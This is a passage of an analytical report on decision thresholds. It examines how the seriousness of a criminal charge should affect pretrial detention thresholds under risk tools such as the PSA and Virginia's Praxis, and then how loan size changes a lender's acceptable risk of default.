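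This estimate comes from one county and counts arrests rather than crimes. The county also detained about 40% of the people charged with violent offences, and they may have been more dangerous than those it released. The "violent" category is broad, so the estimate could miss a stronger pattern among the most serious offences.

A charge-based threshold is partly a crude correction for tools that predict arrests of every kind. A better solution is to predict violent crime directly. If the score estimates the risk of a violent arrest, the charge can help to estimate *p*, and there is less reason to change the threshold as well. Mayson recommends that pretrial tools predict serious violent crime, but of the eight tools in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), only the PSA and COMPAS had a separate score for violence.

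Lowering the threshold because of the charge can also mean counting the same evidence twice. In Mayson's comparison, five of the eight tools already used the current charge as an input. Suppose a violent charge raises a defendant's predicted risk of a violent arrest from 0.04 to 0.07. If the court then lowers the threshold because people with violent charges are more likely to be violent, it adjusts twice for the same fact. The second adjustment is legitimate only if it reflects something the score leaves out, such as evidence that the feared crime would be unusually grave. Anyone who proposes a lower threshold should therefore say whether it corrects *p* or *H*.

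### Bringing the case to trial

The case for a charge-based threshold is stronger when the court fears that the defendant will flee. Flight would deprive the public of a trial for the alleged crime, so the seriousness of that crime directly affects *H*. Suppose that failing to hold a murder trial does a harm of 100 and failing to hold a shoplifting trial does a harm of 10. With *K* = 20, the threshold is 0.20 for the murder defendant and 2 for the shoplifting defendant. A probability can't exceed 1, so the court should never detain the shoplifting defendant for fear of flight. This reasoning doesn't assume guilt, because the public has an interest in a verdict even if it is an acquittal.

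The argument depends on the premise that a serious case matters more, which few would dispute. People with serious charges need not be more likely to flee, and there is some evidence that they aren't. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Risk levels are more predictive than charge severity* reports that in New Orleans about 11% of people with the most violent charges failed to return to court, and that the figure was similar for low-level felonies such as theft and drug possession. Most tools also predict missed hearings rather than flight. A defendant who forgets a hearing and turns up the next day has not escaped trial, so a court that applies the threshold of 0.20 to a missed-hearing score will detain too many people.

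The argument also justifies a lower threshold only for the risk that a defendant will flee or interfere with the case. Mayson points out that the state can restrain defendants to prevent this because courts could not function otherwise, and that it can detain reluctant witnesses for the same reason. The need for a trial doesn't justify a lower threshold for the risk that the defendant will commit unrelated crimes in the meantime.

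### When a long sentence is likely

Courts usually subtract time in pretrial detention from a later prison sentence. A defendant who will serve ten years anyway may lose little by starting early, so *K* seems to be lower when the charge carries a long sentence. This assumes that the court will convict the defendant, that the sentence will be at least as long as the detention, and that the defendant would have received the same sentence if released.

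Mayson estimates that these conditions could hold for only about 6% of American defendants, since felonies make up roughly a quarter of criminal cases and about 24% of felony defendants in the national data went to prison. That share is presumably much higher for murder than for felonies as a whole, so the average understates how often the argument could apply where its supporters would most want to use it.

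But a high share doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that half the defendants with a certain charge will receive a sentence long enough to absorb their detention. If the harm of detention, *K*, is 0 for them and 20 for everyone else, the average is 10 and the threshold falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The court will then detain more people, including more of those for whom *K* is 20, a group that includes every innocent defendant who is acquitted.

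Detention can also help to produce the convictions that seem to justify it. Mayson reports research in Harris County, Texas, which found that about 17% of detained misdemeanour defendants who pleaded guilty would not have been convicted if the court had released them. The law also forbids punishment before trial, so it is difficult to defend detention as an early part of the sentence.

The likely sentence is a better reason to protect people facing minor charges from detention. Holding someone for six months on a charge with a maximum sentence of 30 days is disproportionate even if the person is guilty. A court can avoid this by limiting how long detention lasts, or by ruling it out for minor charges, without lowering the threshold for serious ones.

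### Defendants and everyone else

All three arguments are attempts to connect the charge to a cost or a future harm. Many people also feel that an accusation itself weakens a person's claim to liberty. Mayson tests this intuition with a thought experiment.

Most people would object if a state ran a risk tool on everyone who visited a driving licence office and jailed anyone with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. That is roughly the rate for the highest-risk group in a Florida pretrial tool. If a 16% risk is too low to justify jailing these visitors, what justifies jailing a defendant with the same risk?

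One possible answer is that a judge has found probable cause to believe the defendant committed a crime. Mayson replies that the Supreme Court requires probable cause for extended detention but has never held that it is enough. Another answer is that the state already has the defendant in custody and so is responsible for what the defendant does after release. But if the state quarantined a nurse who had treated Ebola patients, and she committed an assault a week after her release, nobody would blame the state for releasing her, because it had no right to keep her. The state would be responsible for what a released defendant does only if it had a right to keep the defendant, which is the point in dispute.

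One practical argument for a lower threshold for defendants is that detaining them costs less, since the police have already arrested them. Mayson estimates the difference using a cost of $40,300 for an average felony detention (*K*) and $119,812 for an aggravated assault (*H*). *K/H* gives a threshold of 33.64% for defendants. Adding $900 to find and arrest someone who is not a defendant raises it to 34.39%. The detention figure probably understates the value of freedom, and a higher one would raise both thresholds. The gap of less than one percentage point is too small to justify a separate standard, and no current tool could reliably identify the people whose risk falls within it.

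The remaining reason the charge might matter is that the defendant is probably guilty. Someone might argue that a defendant deserves less protection, has forfeited a right by committing a crime, or owes the community reassurance. Each argument depends on the defendant having committed the alleged crime, but fewer than 70% of felony arrests in the United States lead to a conviction. Mayson also cites *In re Winship* (1970), in which the Supreme Court required proof beyond reasonable doubt before a judge could rule that a juvenile was delinquent. The state should not be able to avoid that standard by relying on a defendant's guilt at a bail hearing.

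One reply is that *Winship* concerned final judgments, and Mayson concedes that a short detention might require less proof. But anyone who makes this argument has to say which acts count, how strong the evidence must be and how much restraint each act permits. A threshold that depends only on the charge leaves out the strength of the evidence. If detention depends on probable guilt, a strong assault case could justify it more easily than a weak murder case.

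Baughman (2023), in *Taming Dangerousness*, takes the objection about unproved allegations further and argues that judges should not make findings of fact before trial, because that is the jury's role. Mayson disagrees and would let courts use the charge as evidence of risk. Inkpen and colleagues' data help to show why a court can do this without deciding whether the defendant is guilty, because their figures describe everyone the jail released on a given charge, guilty or innocent. The court does need to decide guilt, at least provisionally, if it treats the alleged robbery as a reason to give the defendant's freedom less weight.

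Mayson's parity principle requires the same standard for detaining defendants as for detaining anyone else, so the threshold for a given feared crime cannot depend on the charge. If the threshold for jailing someone without a charge were a 30% risk of serious violence, it would also be 30% for a robbery defendant and a shoplifting defendant.

The defendants may still have different chances of detention, because the robbery charge could raise the first defendant's predicted risk. Mayson expects that, in practice, perhaps only people with a credible and recent charge of serious crime would exceed a suitable threshold. The results could closely resemble those of a charge-based rule, even though everyone faced the same threshold.

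The parity principle does not set the threshold. Under it, someone who thinks the state may never jail people for crimes they might commit should also oppose preventive detention of defendants. Mayson would allow detention, but only for a "substantial" risk of serious violent crime within six months, and leaves open whether that means 5%, 30% or 60%. In the studies Mayson cites, about 8% of the highest-risk group in COMPAS and 8.6% of those with the PSA's violence flag were arrested for a new violent crime within six months. Both rates are above 5% but far below 30%. There is also a danger that a legislature would apply the parity principle by making it easier to detain people who have not been charged.

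This is a persuasive argument against lowering the threshold merely because the alleged act was serious. But it depends on the premise that a credible accusation does not weaken a person's claim to liberty, which Mayson does not claim to have proved conclusively.

### How the Supreme Court treated seriousness

The leading American decision is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Prosecutors had charged Anthony Salerno, whom they described as the boss of the Genovese crime family, and Vincent Cafaro, an alleged captain, with racketeering offences that included conspiracy to murder. A judge detained both under the Bail Reform Act of 1984 after finding that no conditions of release would keep other people safe. The Court upheld the Act six to three.

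The seriousness of the charge first determines whether the government can ask for detention. As the Court described the Act, a detention hearing was available for crimes of violence, offences that carried life imprisonment or death, serious drug offences and certain repeat offenders. The Court relied on this limit in finding that the Act was not excessive. It also noted that Congress had found people arrested for these offences far more likely to be responsible for dangerous acts after arrest, which is a claim about *p*.

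At the hearing, the judge considers the seriousness of the charge and the seriousness of the danger as separate factors. The charge alone is not enough, and the government must show by clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions can reasonably assure the community's safety. This standard of proof does not set a risk threshold, since a judge could be very sure that a defendant's risk is 10% and still not know whether 10% is high enough to justify detention. The U.S. Supreme Court gave no figure and did not say that a more serious charge lowers the risk the government must show.

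In this report's terms, the Act sets an unreachable threshold for most minor charges and a single, unspecified standard for the rest. Schnacke (2017), in *“Model” Bail Laws*, calls this first step a "detention eligibility net" and considers replacing charge-based rules entirely with risk-based ones too simplistic. The step can be worthwhile even if the charge predicts little, because it limits the state's power and keeps people with minor charges out of jail. However, some dangerous people go free because their current charge is minor. Releasing them is compatible with the parity principle, which limits whom the state may detain but does not require it to detain everyone it could.

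*Salerno* also bears on the objection that detention becomes punishment before conviction. If Congress did not intend to punish, the Court asks whether the restriction has another purpose and whether it is excessive for that purpose. A lower threshold passes this test more easily if its purpose is to prevent more serious crimes than if it is to give robbers what they deserve. Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought the test far too weak. He imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit much of the violent crime, often at night, and imposing a curfew on all of them. He argued that the curfew would count as regulation, not punishment, under the majority's reasoning.

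A last objection is that a charge-based threshold judges people as members of a category, when the decision should be individual. The U.S. Supreme Court did stress that defendants can have a lawyer, testify and question witnesses at the hearing. But the objection also applies to risk scores, which rely on categories such as age and past missed hearings. The objection is stronger when a charge reduces the weight given to other information. Some laws presume that people with certain charges should stay in jail. *The Presumption for Detention Statute's Relationship to Release Rates Revisited*, by Austin, Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp, found that the federal version had its largest effect on the lowest-risk defendants, whose release rate was 22 percentage points lower when it applied. In Virginia, according to *Impacts of Presumptions Against Bail on Pretrial Release and Public Safety* (2023),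 courts released 50% of defendants subject to such presumptions and 83% of others, and many of those they detained had the lowest risk ratings.

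## How bail rules combine charge and risk score

A court that looks at both the charge and a risk score has to decide how far one can outweigh the other. Many American jurisdictions settle this in advance with a decision matrix, a table that gives a recommendation for each combination. Anyone can work out the risk threshold for each type of charge from the table, even if the officials who filled it in never wrote the thresholds down.

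### Virginia's Praxis

In Virginia, pretrial staff score defendants on the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) and use a matrix called the Praxis to decide what to recommend to the judge. *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) & Praxis Overview* (Rose, 2018) presents the version revised in 2016. The percentage beside each risk level is the share of supervised defendants who "failed" before trial, meaning they missed a hearing, were arrested again or broke their release conditions.

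| Risk level | Non-violent misdemeanour | Driving under the influence | Non-violent felony | Violent misdemeanour | Violent felony or firearm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (6.1%) | Release | Release | Release | Release | Level II |
| 2 (9.8%) | Release | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Level III |
| 3 (14.9%) | Monitoring | Monitoring | Level I | Level I | Detain |
| 4 (21.4%) | Level I | Level I | Level II | Level II | Detain |
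| 5 (29.3%) | Level II | Level II | Level III | Detain | Detain |
| 6 (37.1%) | Detain | Detain | Detain | Detain | Detain |

Monitoring consists of court reminders and checks for new charges. Supervision adds meetings with a pretrial officer: monthly at Level I, every other week at Level II and weekly at Level III.

An unemployed man with a criminal record and another charge pending would score 5 points, which puts him at risk level 3. If his new charge is a non-violent misdemeanour, staff recommend release with monitoring. If it is a violent misdemeanour, they recommend release with monthly meetings, and if it is a violent felony, they recommend detention. At this risk level, going from the least serious charge to the most serious changes the recommendation as much as raising the risk from level 3 to level 6.

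If he is charged with felony theft, the charge affects both his risk level and his column. The VPRAI adds 3 points for a felony charge of theft, fraud or drugs, which raises him to level 4, and he moves to the non-violent felony column. The Praxis favours releasing him, although his group now has a failure rate of 21.4%, and staff recommend meetings every other week. If the charge were a violent felony, the Praxis would favour detaining him, although the failure rate for that group is lower, at 14.9%.

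"Failure" is a poor basis for detention because it includes breaches of release conditions, which may harm no one. At level 3, 8.6% of defendants had such a breach and only 5.4% had a new arrest. Rates of new arrest are a better guide to the harms that would justify this grid. Under *K/H*, and leaving missed hearings aside, detaining people at level 3 makes sense only if a new arrest is at least 18.5 times as bad as a detention. Releasing people at level 5, where 9.6% had a new arrest, makes sense only if a new arrest is less than about 10.4 times as bad. The Praxis detains people at level 3 for violent felonies and releases people at level 5 for non-violent charges. If detention is equally bad for everyone detained, the Praxis therefore treats a new arrest as at least 1.8 times as harmful when the original charge was a violent felony or involved a firearm. The grid is also consistent with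 a ratio as high as 3.9.

Inkpen and colleagues' data on new arrests supported a ratio of about 1.45, or about 2 if only violence mattered. Their violent category was broader than the Praxis's, so a higher ratio may be right for violent felonies. Still, the Praxis is at the strict end of what the evidence supports.

*Risk-Based Pretrial Release Recommendation and Supervision Guidelines* (Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance, 2015) followed 14,382 defendants under supervision in Virginia. The failure rate was 9.1% for violent charges, 21.4% for theft and fraud, and 23.0% for drug charges. The study tested and confirmed an assumption in an earlier version of the Praxis, that the charge is related to the outcome. But the recommendations are stricter for violent charges, where defendants failed less often, so a higher failure rate can't be the reason for the strict column. Judges may have already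 detained the most dangerous of these defendants, which would lower the rate among the rest. Unless that explains the low rate, the case for the column has to rest on how much harm a new offence would do.

Mesa County in Colorado used a similar grid but reserved detention for fewer people. In the version that the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Pretrial* describes, only violent felony charges lead to a presumption of detention. Defendants with any other charge get some form of release, even at the highest risk level, whereas the Praxis recommends detention for everyone at level 6.

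### New Jersey's framework

Early users of the PSA combined its scores with the charge in a Decision Making Framework. New Jersey kept this approach long after the tool's sponsors had abandoned it. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) has twelve steps, and the matrix of scores first appears in the ninth.

Suppose a defendant scores 3 for failure to appear and 4 for new arrest, with no violence flag and no other pending cases. The table shows how the recommendation changes with the charge.

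| Current charge | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, if serious enough to be eligible for detention | One phone call and one meeting a month | Matrix of scores |
| Unlawful possession of a handgun | Phone calls and meetings every other week | One-level increase |
| A charge under the No Early Release Act that is on no other list | Phone calls and meetings every other week | One-level increase |
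| Both of the previous two charges | The same, with electronic monitoring or home detention | Two increases |
| First-degree robbery or carjacking | No release | Automatic |
| Murder | No release | Automatic |

Defendants charged with carjacking or murder get the same recommendation whatever their scores, so the threshold is in effect zero. *K/H* can be zero only if detention has no cost. New Jersey law does not allow detention for minor offences unrelated to domestic violence, so the framework reduces the recommendation for these defendants, if they score 6, from "no release" to release with phone calls and meetings every other week. For anyone the state can legally detain, a 6 on either scale leads to a recommendation against release.

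The one-level increases are crude because their effect depends on where the defendant starts. An increase adds a monthly phone call for a defendant whom the matrix would otherwise release without supervision, but it means a recommendation of jail for one already at the strictest level of release. The seriousness of the charge might justify the phone call but not jail, because the cost *K* is much higher for jail.

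A current violent charge also counts twice. The framework recommends against release when a defendant has both that charge and the violence flag, but the PSA already uses the charge to decide whether to raise the flag.

Recent changes to the framework followed changes in the criminal law. Grant (2022), in *Criminal Justice Reform*, announced revisions after the state passed a law on certain firearm offences. In October 2024 another law created the offences of home invasion burglary and residential burglary. The Supreme Court of New Jersey (2024) responded with an order on arrest procedure, accompanied by a revised framework. A home invasion charge now automatically leads to a recommendation against release, while a residential burglary charge does so only with a firearm charge. Neither rule depends on how often people with these charges reoffend.

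A PSA matrix can also leave the charge out. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, a defendant with scores of 3 and 4 gets one phone call and one meeting a month whether the charge is theft or robbery. A violent charge can still matter through the violence flag, which raises the risk level by one. The highest level leads to a detention hearing, and the matrix specifies supervision in case the judge releases the defendant.

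### Why the PSA's sponsors dropped automatic increases

In 2018 Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind the PSA, replaced the Decision Making Framework with the Release Conditions Matrix. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* explains the change and urges early users to switch too. A judge should first decide under the law whether to release the defendant, and only then consult the matrix to choose conditions.

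APPR advises against "bump-ups", which automatically move a defendant to a stricter level because of the charge. It argues that bump-ups can undermine the research behind the tool, and that courts should decide on conditions case by case. Judges can still respond to the facts behind a serious charge.

The point about research is only partly convincing. PSA scores estimate *p*, while a team that wants stricter conditions for a rape charge may be thinking of *H*, which the scores do not measure. But stricter conditions are worthwhile only if (*p − q*)*H* exceeds *K*, and APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* gives reason to doubt that they reduce the risk enough. According to the guide, research has not shown that pretrial monitoring reduces arrests, apart from one study that found a benefit only after 180 days. Two studies of defendants who were likely to succeed anyway found that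 monitoring had no effect or made their outcomes worse. If *p − q* is zero, an automatic increase achieves nothing, however serious the charge, which is a better argument against bump-ups than the one APPR puts first.

APPR also says that no matrix should recommend detention. Detention requires a hearing and a finding that no conditions of release would be enough. A PSA score can't establish this, since it doesn't estimate how a particular defendant would behave under each possible set of conditions. Besides, most people with high scores succeed on release. APPR advises against colouring the cells for high scores orange or red, in case this alarms judges.

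But the implementation guide allows the charge to affect the recommendation. For example, a person with no criminal history who faces a first-degree violent charge would score very low on the PSA and might get few or no conditions. According to the guide, many jurisdictions advise judges to consider a higher release level, or even the highest, for certain serious violent charges, regardless of the scores. The guide leaves this policy choice to the local team but warns that too many exceptions would leave the rule with little effect.

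The two documents are consistent as written, because one rejects automatic increases and the other allows a suggestion that the judge consider an increase. How much they differ in practice depends on how much such a suggestion influences judges.

### How recommendations change decisions

When Kentucky changed its bail policy in June 2011, its risk score classed 0–5 as low, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. Judges already had access to these risk levels. The new policy added a recommendation against money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk.

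*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared defendants just below the cut-off for high risk with those just above it, before and after the June 2011 change. A defendant with 13 points and one with 14 are about equally risky, but only the one with 13 was recommended for leniency after the change. They already had different labels, "moderate" and "high", before the change, so comparing the two periods removes the effect of the labels.

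For defendants just below the cut-off, decisions without money bail rose by about 40%. The policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they were already doing in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this requirement, the recommendation itself accounts for an increase of 30–40%. Albright found that decisions without money bail also rose, by about 15 percentage points, for people with misdemeanour charges and no risk factors, whose low risk must have been obvious.

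Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge, because whoever designed it takes some of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. By the same reasoning, advice to consider the strictest release level for a violent charge would make leniency riskier for the judge. This suggests that optional guidance could work much like a bump-up, but it is an extrapolation, because Albright studied only recommendations for leniency.

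A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that risk tools had little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky. That is compatible with Albright's result, because some defendants who avoided money bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home.

In Virginia, Danner and colleagues tested the Praxis by randomly assigning the state's 29 pretrial agencies to four groups. One group was trained in the Praxis, one in supervision techniques, one in both, and one in neither. Officers trained in the Praxis followed its recommendation on release about 80% of the time. When they didn't, they were nearly always harsher than it recommended, as judges were in the Utah trial.

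In the Praxis areas, judges released 14.5% of defendants at first appearance without requiring money up front, compared with 8.9% elsewhere, a ratio of about 1.6. Danner and colleagues report that judges in the Praxis areas did so 1.9 times more often, but that figure is an odds ratio adjusted for risk, charge and demographics. Judges granted this kind of release in only about 29% of the cases where an officer recommended it.

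After adjustment, supervised defendants' odds of missing court and of a new arrest were both about 20% lower in the Praxis areas than in the comparison areas. This is encouraging, but the Praxis changed who got released and supervised, so the two groups may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The analysis also appears to treat thousands of defendants as independent cases, although only 29 agencies took part in the random assignment, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

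The experiment tested the training, matrix and support together, so it can't show whether the matrix's strict column for violent felonies helped.

A risk score's effect on decisions also depends on how much weight the matrix gives it. In *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, Lowder, Kamara and Kent (2023) collected matrices from 29 Indiana counties that used the same risk tool, and found that the matrices gave more weight to the charge than to the risk assessment. They estimate that, if judges followed recommendations at their usual rate, the risk assessment would explain only 20–36% of the variation in decisions. A county can therefore adopt a validated tool and still base its recommendations mostly on the charge.

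Staff can still recommend detention when the matrix leaves it out. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) covers 8,486 people in a large county in the south-eastern United States. The county's matrix had no recommendation to detain, but officers could enter one in the data system, and did for 78% of defendants.

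| Officer's recommendation | Defendants | Judge released | Judge detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1,867 | 81% | 19% |
| Detain | 6,619 | 55% | 45% |

Most of these defendants had low or middling scores, and officers recommended detention more often than release at nearly every score. Judges were far more lenient and agreed with the officers in only 53% of cases. APPR's change had removed detention from the grid, where anyone could see which scores led to it, and left individual officers to decide when to recommend it. This made the written policy more lenient, but the policy no longer described what officers were recommending.

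### Release without a judge in Kentucky

Kentucky also combines charge and risk to decide whom to release without involving a judge. According to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, the programme began in 2015 and became mandatory for most misdemeanours in 2017. Courts could also use it for many low-level felonies, but did not. In April 2020, during the pandemic, the state's Supreme Court temporarily extended mandatory release to people charged with non-violent, non-sexual felonies of the lowest class, unless they had a high risk of new criminal activity.

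The programme is still running. According to Darcy's *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (2026), staff must check whether each new arrestee qualifies. To qualify, a defendant must be rated low or moderate risk and be charged with a non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanour. Anyone who fails either test goes to a judge, whom staff must contact within 24 hours of booking. The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* adds that certain low-level felonies now qualify too.

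This rule uses a serious charge to trigger a closer look, without presuming that the person should stay in jail. Someone charged with robbery who has a low score loses automatic release but can still persuade a judge to release them. The rule is also easy to apply and gets people out quickly, which matters because even a day or two in jail can do harm.

Albright's *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (2025) estimates the effects of automatically releasing low-level arrestees. Total hours in detention fell by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. If a missed hearing on a minor charge does little harm, this looks like a good trade-off. A court that gave great weight to every missed hearing could disagree, though it might first try better reminders. The result applies to minor charges and does not show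 what would happen if the state automatically released people facing serious ones.

### Presumptions in the statute book

A legislature can also override the matrix by presuming that people facing certain charges should stay in jail unless they show otherwise. *Impacts of Presumptions Against Bail on Pretrial Release and Public Safety* traces Virginia's presumptions to 1996, when they covered three situations involving major drug dealing. Lawmakers expanded the list ten times, until it covered more than 40 circumstances, and then repealed all of it in 2021.

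The study used records of 11,487 adults from October 2017. At least 9.5% faced a presumption, and another 22.7% may have. Adjusting for charge, risk rating, locality and other factors, the study estimates that courts released 60% of defendants who faced a presumption and 84% of those who did not. Defendants with a presumption spent an average of 85 days in jail before trial, and the others spent 27.

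Among the people whom courts did release, fewer than 5% in either group had a new violent charge before trial. The estimated difference in new arrests of any kind was close to zero. The study concludes that the presumptions had no public safety benefit, but this goes too far for three reasons:

- Judges may have released the safer half of the defendants who faced a presumption. The study argues against this because its estimates barely changed as it adjusted for more factors, but judges can respond to facts that are not in the data.
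- The margin of error allows for an increase in new violent charges of up to 4 percentage points. That would be a large increase on a rate below 5%.
- Jail prevents some crimes even if the people in it are no riskier than average. The results suggest that the presumptions were bad at selecting dangerous people, which is different from preventing no crime at all.

The costs still make the policy hard to defend. The presumptions added about 58 days in jail per defendant, at $87.20 a day. Even under the generous assumption that 5% of these defendants would have had a new violent charge and the extra jail time prevented every one, preventing one such charge would mean holding 20 people for 58 extra days each, at a cost of about $101,000. That is not far below the $119,812 that Mayson uses for the harm of an aggravated assault, and it excludes any value for the freedom of the 19 people who would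 not have had a violent charge. More realistic assumptions about how many offences the extra days prevent would make the cost higher.

As in the federal courts, the presumptions reduced release at least as much for defendants with the lowest risk ratings as for those with the highest. This is expected from a rule based on the charge, because high-risk defendants often stay in jail anyway, so the presumption mostly affects people whom a judge would otherwise release.

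Laws that single out serious charges remain common. According to *Pretrial Preventive Detention (2020)*, at least 22 states and the District of Columbia allowed preventive detention for some people arrested for specified serious offences as of 2019. In 2025 North Carolina passed Iryna's Law, which creates a presumption against release that defendants with violent charges must overcome. The same year, Texas amended its constitution to require judges to deny bail for murder and certain other serious felonies if prosecutors prove that release would not secure the defendant's return to court or protect the public. Neither law sets a numerical risk threshold.

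## How loan size changes the acceptable risk of default

A lender can calculate its threshold more easily than a court, because both of its errors cost money. If a bank refuses someone who would have repaid, it loses the profit on the loan, and if it approves someone who defaults, it loses part of what it lent. A bigger loan increases both the possible profit and the possible loss. In the simplest case, both grow in proportion to the loan, so the acceptable risk of default stays the same.

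### The lender's rule

Suppose someone with a predicted risk of default *p* applies for a loan of amount *A*. The lender also needs to know:

- the net margin *m*, which is the profit per dollar lent if the borrower repays, over the whole life of the loan and after the lender has paid for the money it lends
- the loss given default *d*, which is the share of the loan that the lender fails to recover if the borrower defaults
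- the fixed cost *F* of setting up and servicing the loan, which is the same for any amount.

The lender earns *mA* with probability 1 − *p*, loses *dA* with probability *p*, and pays *F* either way. Its expected profit is (1 − *p*)*mA* − *pdA* − *F*, which is positive when

*p* < (*m* − *F/A*)/(*m* + *d*).

If *F* is zero, *A* drops out and the threshold is *m*/(*m* + *d*). With a margin of 10% and a loss given default of 60%, the threshold is 14.3% for a loan of any size. This is the earlier formula *K/(K+H)*, with *mA* as the cost of a wrongful refusal and *dA* as the cost of a default. The formula was controversial for bail because it ignores the harm of detaining people who would have offended. This omission doesn't matter for a lender, which loses nothing by refusing someone who would have defaulted.

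A fixed cost makes size matter. The table uses *m* = 0.10 and *F* = $100, which are invented figures.

| Loan | Profit if repaid, before fixed cost | Loss in a default (*d* = 0.60) | Threshold (*d* = 0.60) | Threshold (*d* = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 | $1,200 | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $12,000 | 13.6% | 10.6% |

So the acceptable risk *rises* with the size of the loan, because the fixed cost of $100 is half the profit on a $2,000 loan but only a twentieth of the profit on a $20,000 loan. This lender would approve the woman in the earlier example, who wanted $10,000 and had a predicted risk of 8%, but would refuse her if she asked for $2,000 at the same risk. It would refuse everyone who asked for less than $1,000, because the profit would not cover the fixed cost even if the borrower were certain to repay.

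Fraud checks follow the opposite rule. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) derives a threshold that falls as the payment gets larger, as in the earlier credit card example. The rules differ because, in lending, the benefit of approval also grows with the amount.

The larger loan might also have a higher loss given default. If *d* is 0.80 for the $20,000 loan, its threshold falls from 13.6% to 10.6%, which is still above the 7.1% for the $2,000 loan. Even if the lender lost everything in a default, the threshold would be 8.6%. A lower margin has a stronger effect. If competition cut the margin on the $20,000 loan to 5%, with *d* still at 0.60, its threshold would be 6.9%, slightly below that of the $2,000 loan.

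*F* should include only the costs that approval adds, because the lender has already paid to assess the application by the time it decides. The formula assumes that borrowers default while still owing the whole amount. If they typically default after repaying half, the loss per dollar originally lent is 0.30 instead of 0.60, and the threshold for the $20,000 loan rises to almost 24%.

### An early test with loan-specific costs

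In *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees*, Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten (2015) tested loan-specific costs on credit data, using a cost table with separate figures for each applicant.

| Decision | Applicant would default | Applicant would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | Lost profit on this loan, minus the expected profit from lending to someone else |
| Approve | Credit line × loss given default | 0 |

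If the lender refuses this applicant, it is assumed to lend the money to an average applicant instead. The expected profit from that other loan is a fixed amount, so it affects the threshold much as a fixed cost does. If it is $50, and *m* and *d* are 0.10 and 0.60, the threshold is 11.1% for a $2,000 loan and 14.0% for a $20,000 loan. The table is slightly inconsistent because it assigns zero to refusing a person who would have defaulted, even though the lender could lend that money to someone else too.

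Correa Bahnsen and colleagues used two public datasets. One, from a 2011 competition called Give Me Some Credit, had 112,915 borrowers, of whom 6.7% got into financial distress. The other, from a Brazilian lender, dated from around 2004 and had 38,969 credit card applicants, with a default rate of 19.9%. The researchers measured savings against the cost of approving everyone or refusing everyone, whichever was lower.

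| Method | Savings, Give Me Some Credit | Savings, Brazilian data |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, ordinary training | 15% | 3% |
| Random forest, trained on equal numbers of defaulters and repayers | 50% | 12% |
| Random forest with loan-specific costs in the decision | 49% | 31% |
| Trees with loan-specific costs in training and combination by majority vote | 52% | 31% |

These results support taking costs into account, but they are weaker evidence for varying the threshold by loan. Training on equal numbers of defaulters and repayers makes a model overestimate the risk of default, which has roughly the same effect as lowering the threshold from 50% to the actual default rate. In the first dataset, training this way saved as much as using loan-specific costs. Using loan-specific costs did much better on the Brazilian data, but the study did not compare it with the best single threshold,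 so we can't tell how much of the gain came from treating loans differently.

Accuracy predicted savings poorly. On the Brazilian data, the model with the best F1 score, a common measure of how well a model identifies defaulters, saved 18.5%, while the most profitable model saved 31.5%.

### Large losses, capital and collateral

The rule treats a lender as indifferent between many small losses and one large loss with the same average. Suppose a lender can make 100 loans of $2,000 or one loan of $200,000, all with a 5% risk of default and a loss given default of 60%. The expected loss is $6,000 in both cases. If the 100 borrowers default independently, there is only about a 1% chance of losing more than $12,000. With the single loan, there is a 5% chance of losing $120,000, which could ruin a small lender. (A recession can make many small borrowers default together, so the real difference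 is smaller.)

A lender can account for this danger by adding a cost *k* per dollar lent, which changes the threshold to (*m* − *k* − *F/A*)/(*m* + *d*). If *k* rises with loan size, the acceptable risk can fall for very large loans.

Capital rules have a similar effect. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses that are larger than expected, and shareholders want a return on it. If that return costs the bank 1% of every loan, the thresholds fall by the same 1.4 percentage points for $2,000 and $20,000 loans. Capital rules make the threshold depend on loan size only if they require more capital per dollar for larger loans or limit how much a bank can lend to one borrower.

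Many large loans are secured by a house or car that the lender can sell after a default, so the threshold also depends on the value of the collateral relative to the loan. Suppose two people each buy a $200,000 house, and the lender could recover $150,000 from either house after a default. A buyer with a 20% deposit borrows $160,000, so the lender would lose $10,000, or about 6% of the loan. A buyer with a 5% deposit borrows $190,000, so the lender would lose $40,000, or about 21%. With a margin of 3% and no fixed cost, the threshold is about 32% for the first buyer and 12% for the second. The smaller loan has the higher threshold here because the buyer's larger deposit means that selling the house would recover a larger share of the loan.

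### When a larger loan makes default more likely

So far *p* has stayed the same whatever the lender offers. But a larger loan usually means larger payments, which are harder to keep up after a job loss or an illness. A larger loan can therefore raise the borrower's actual risk faster than it raises the acceptable risk. The table continues the example of the woman who wants $10,000, using *d* = 0.60 and the same margin and fixed cost as before. The risks for the other amounts are invented.

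| Loan | Her predicted risk | Threshold | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 4% | 7.1% | $44 |
| $5,000 | 5% | 11.4% | $225 |
| $10,000 | 8% | 12.9% | $340 |
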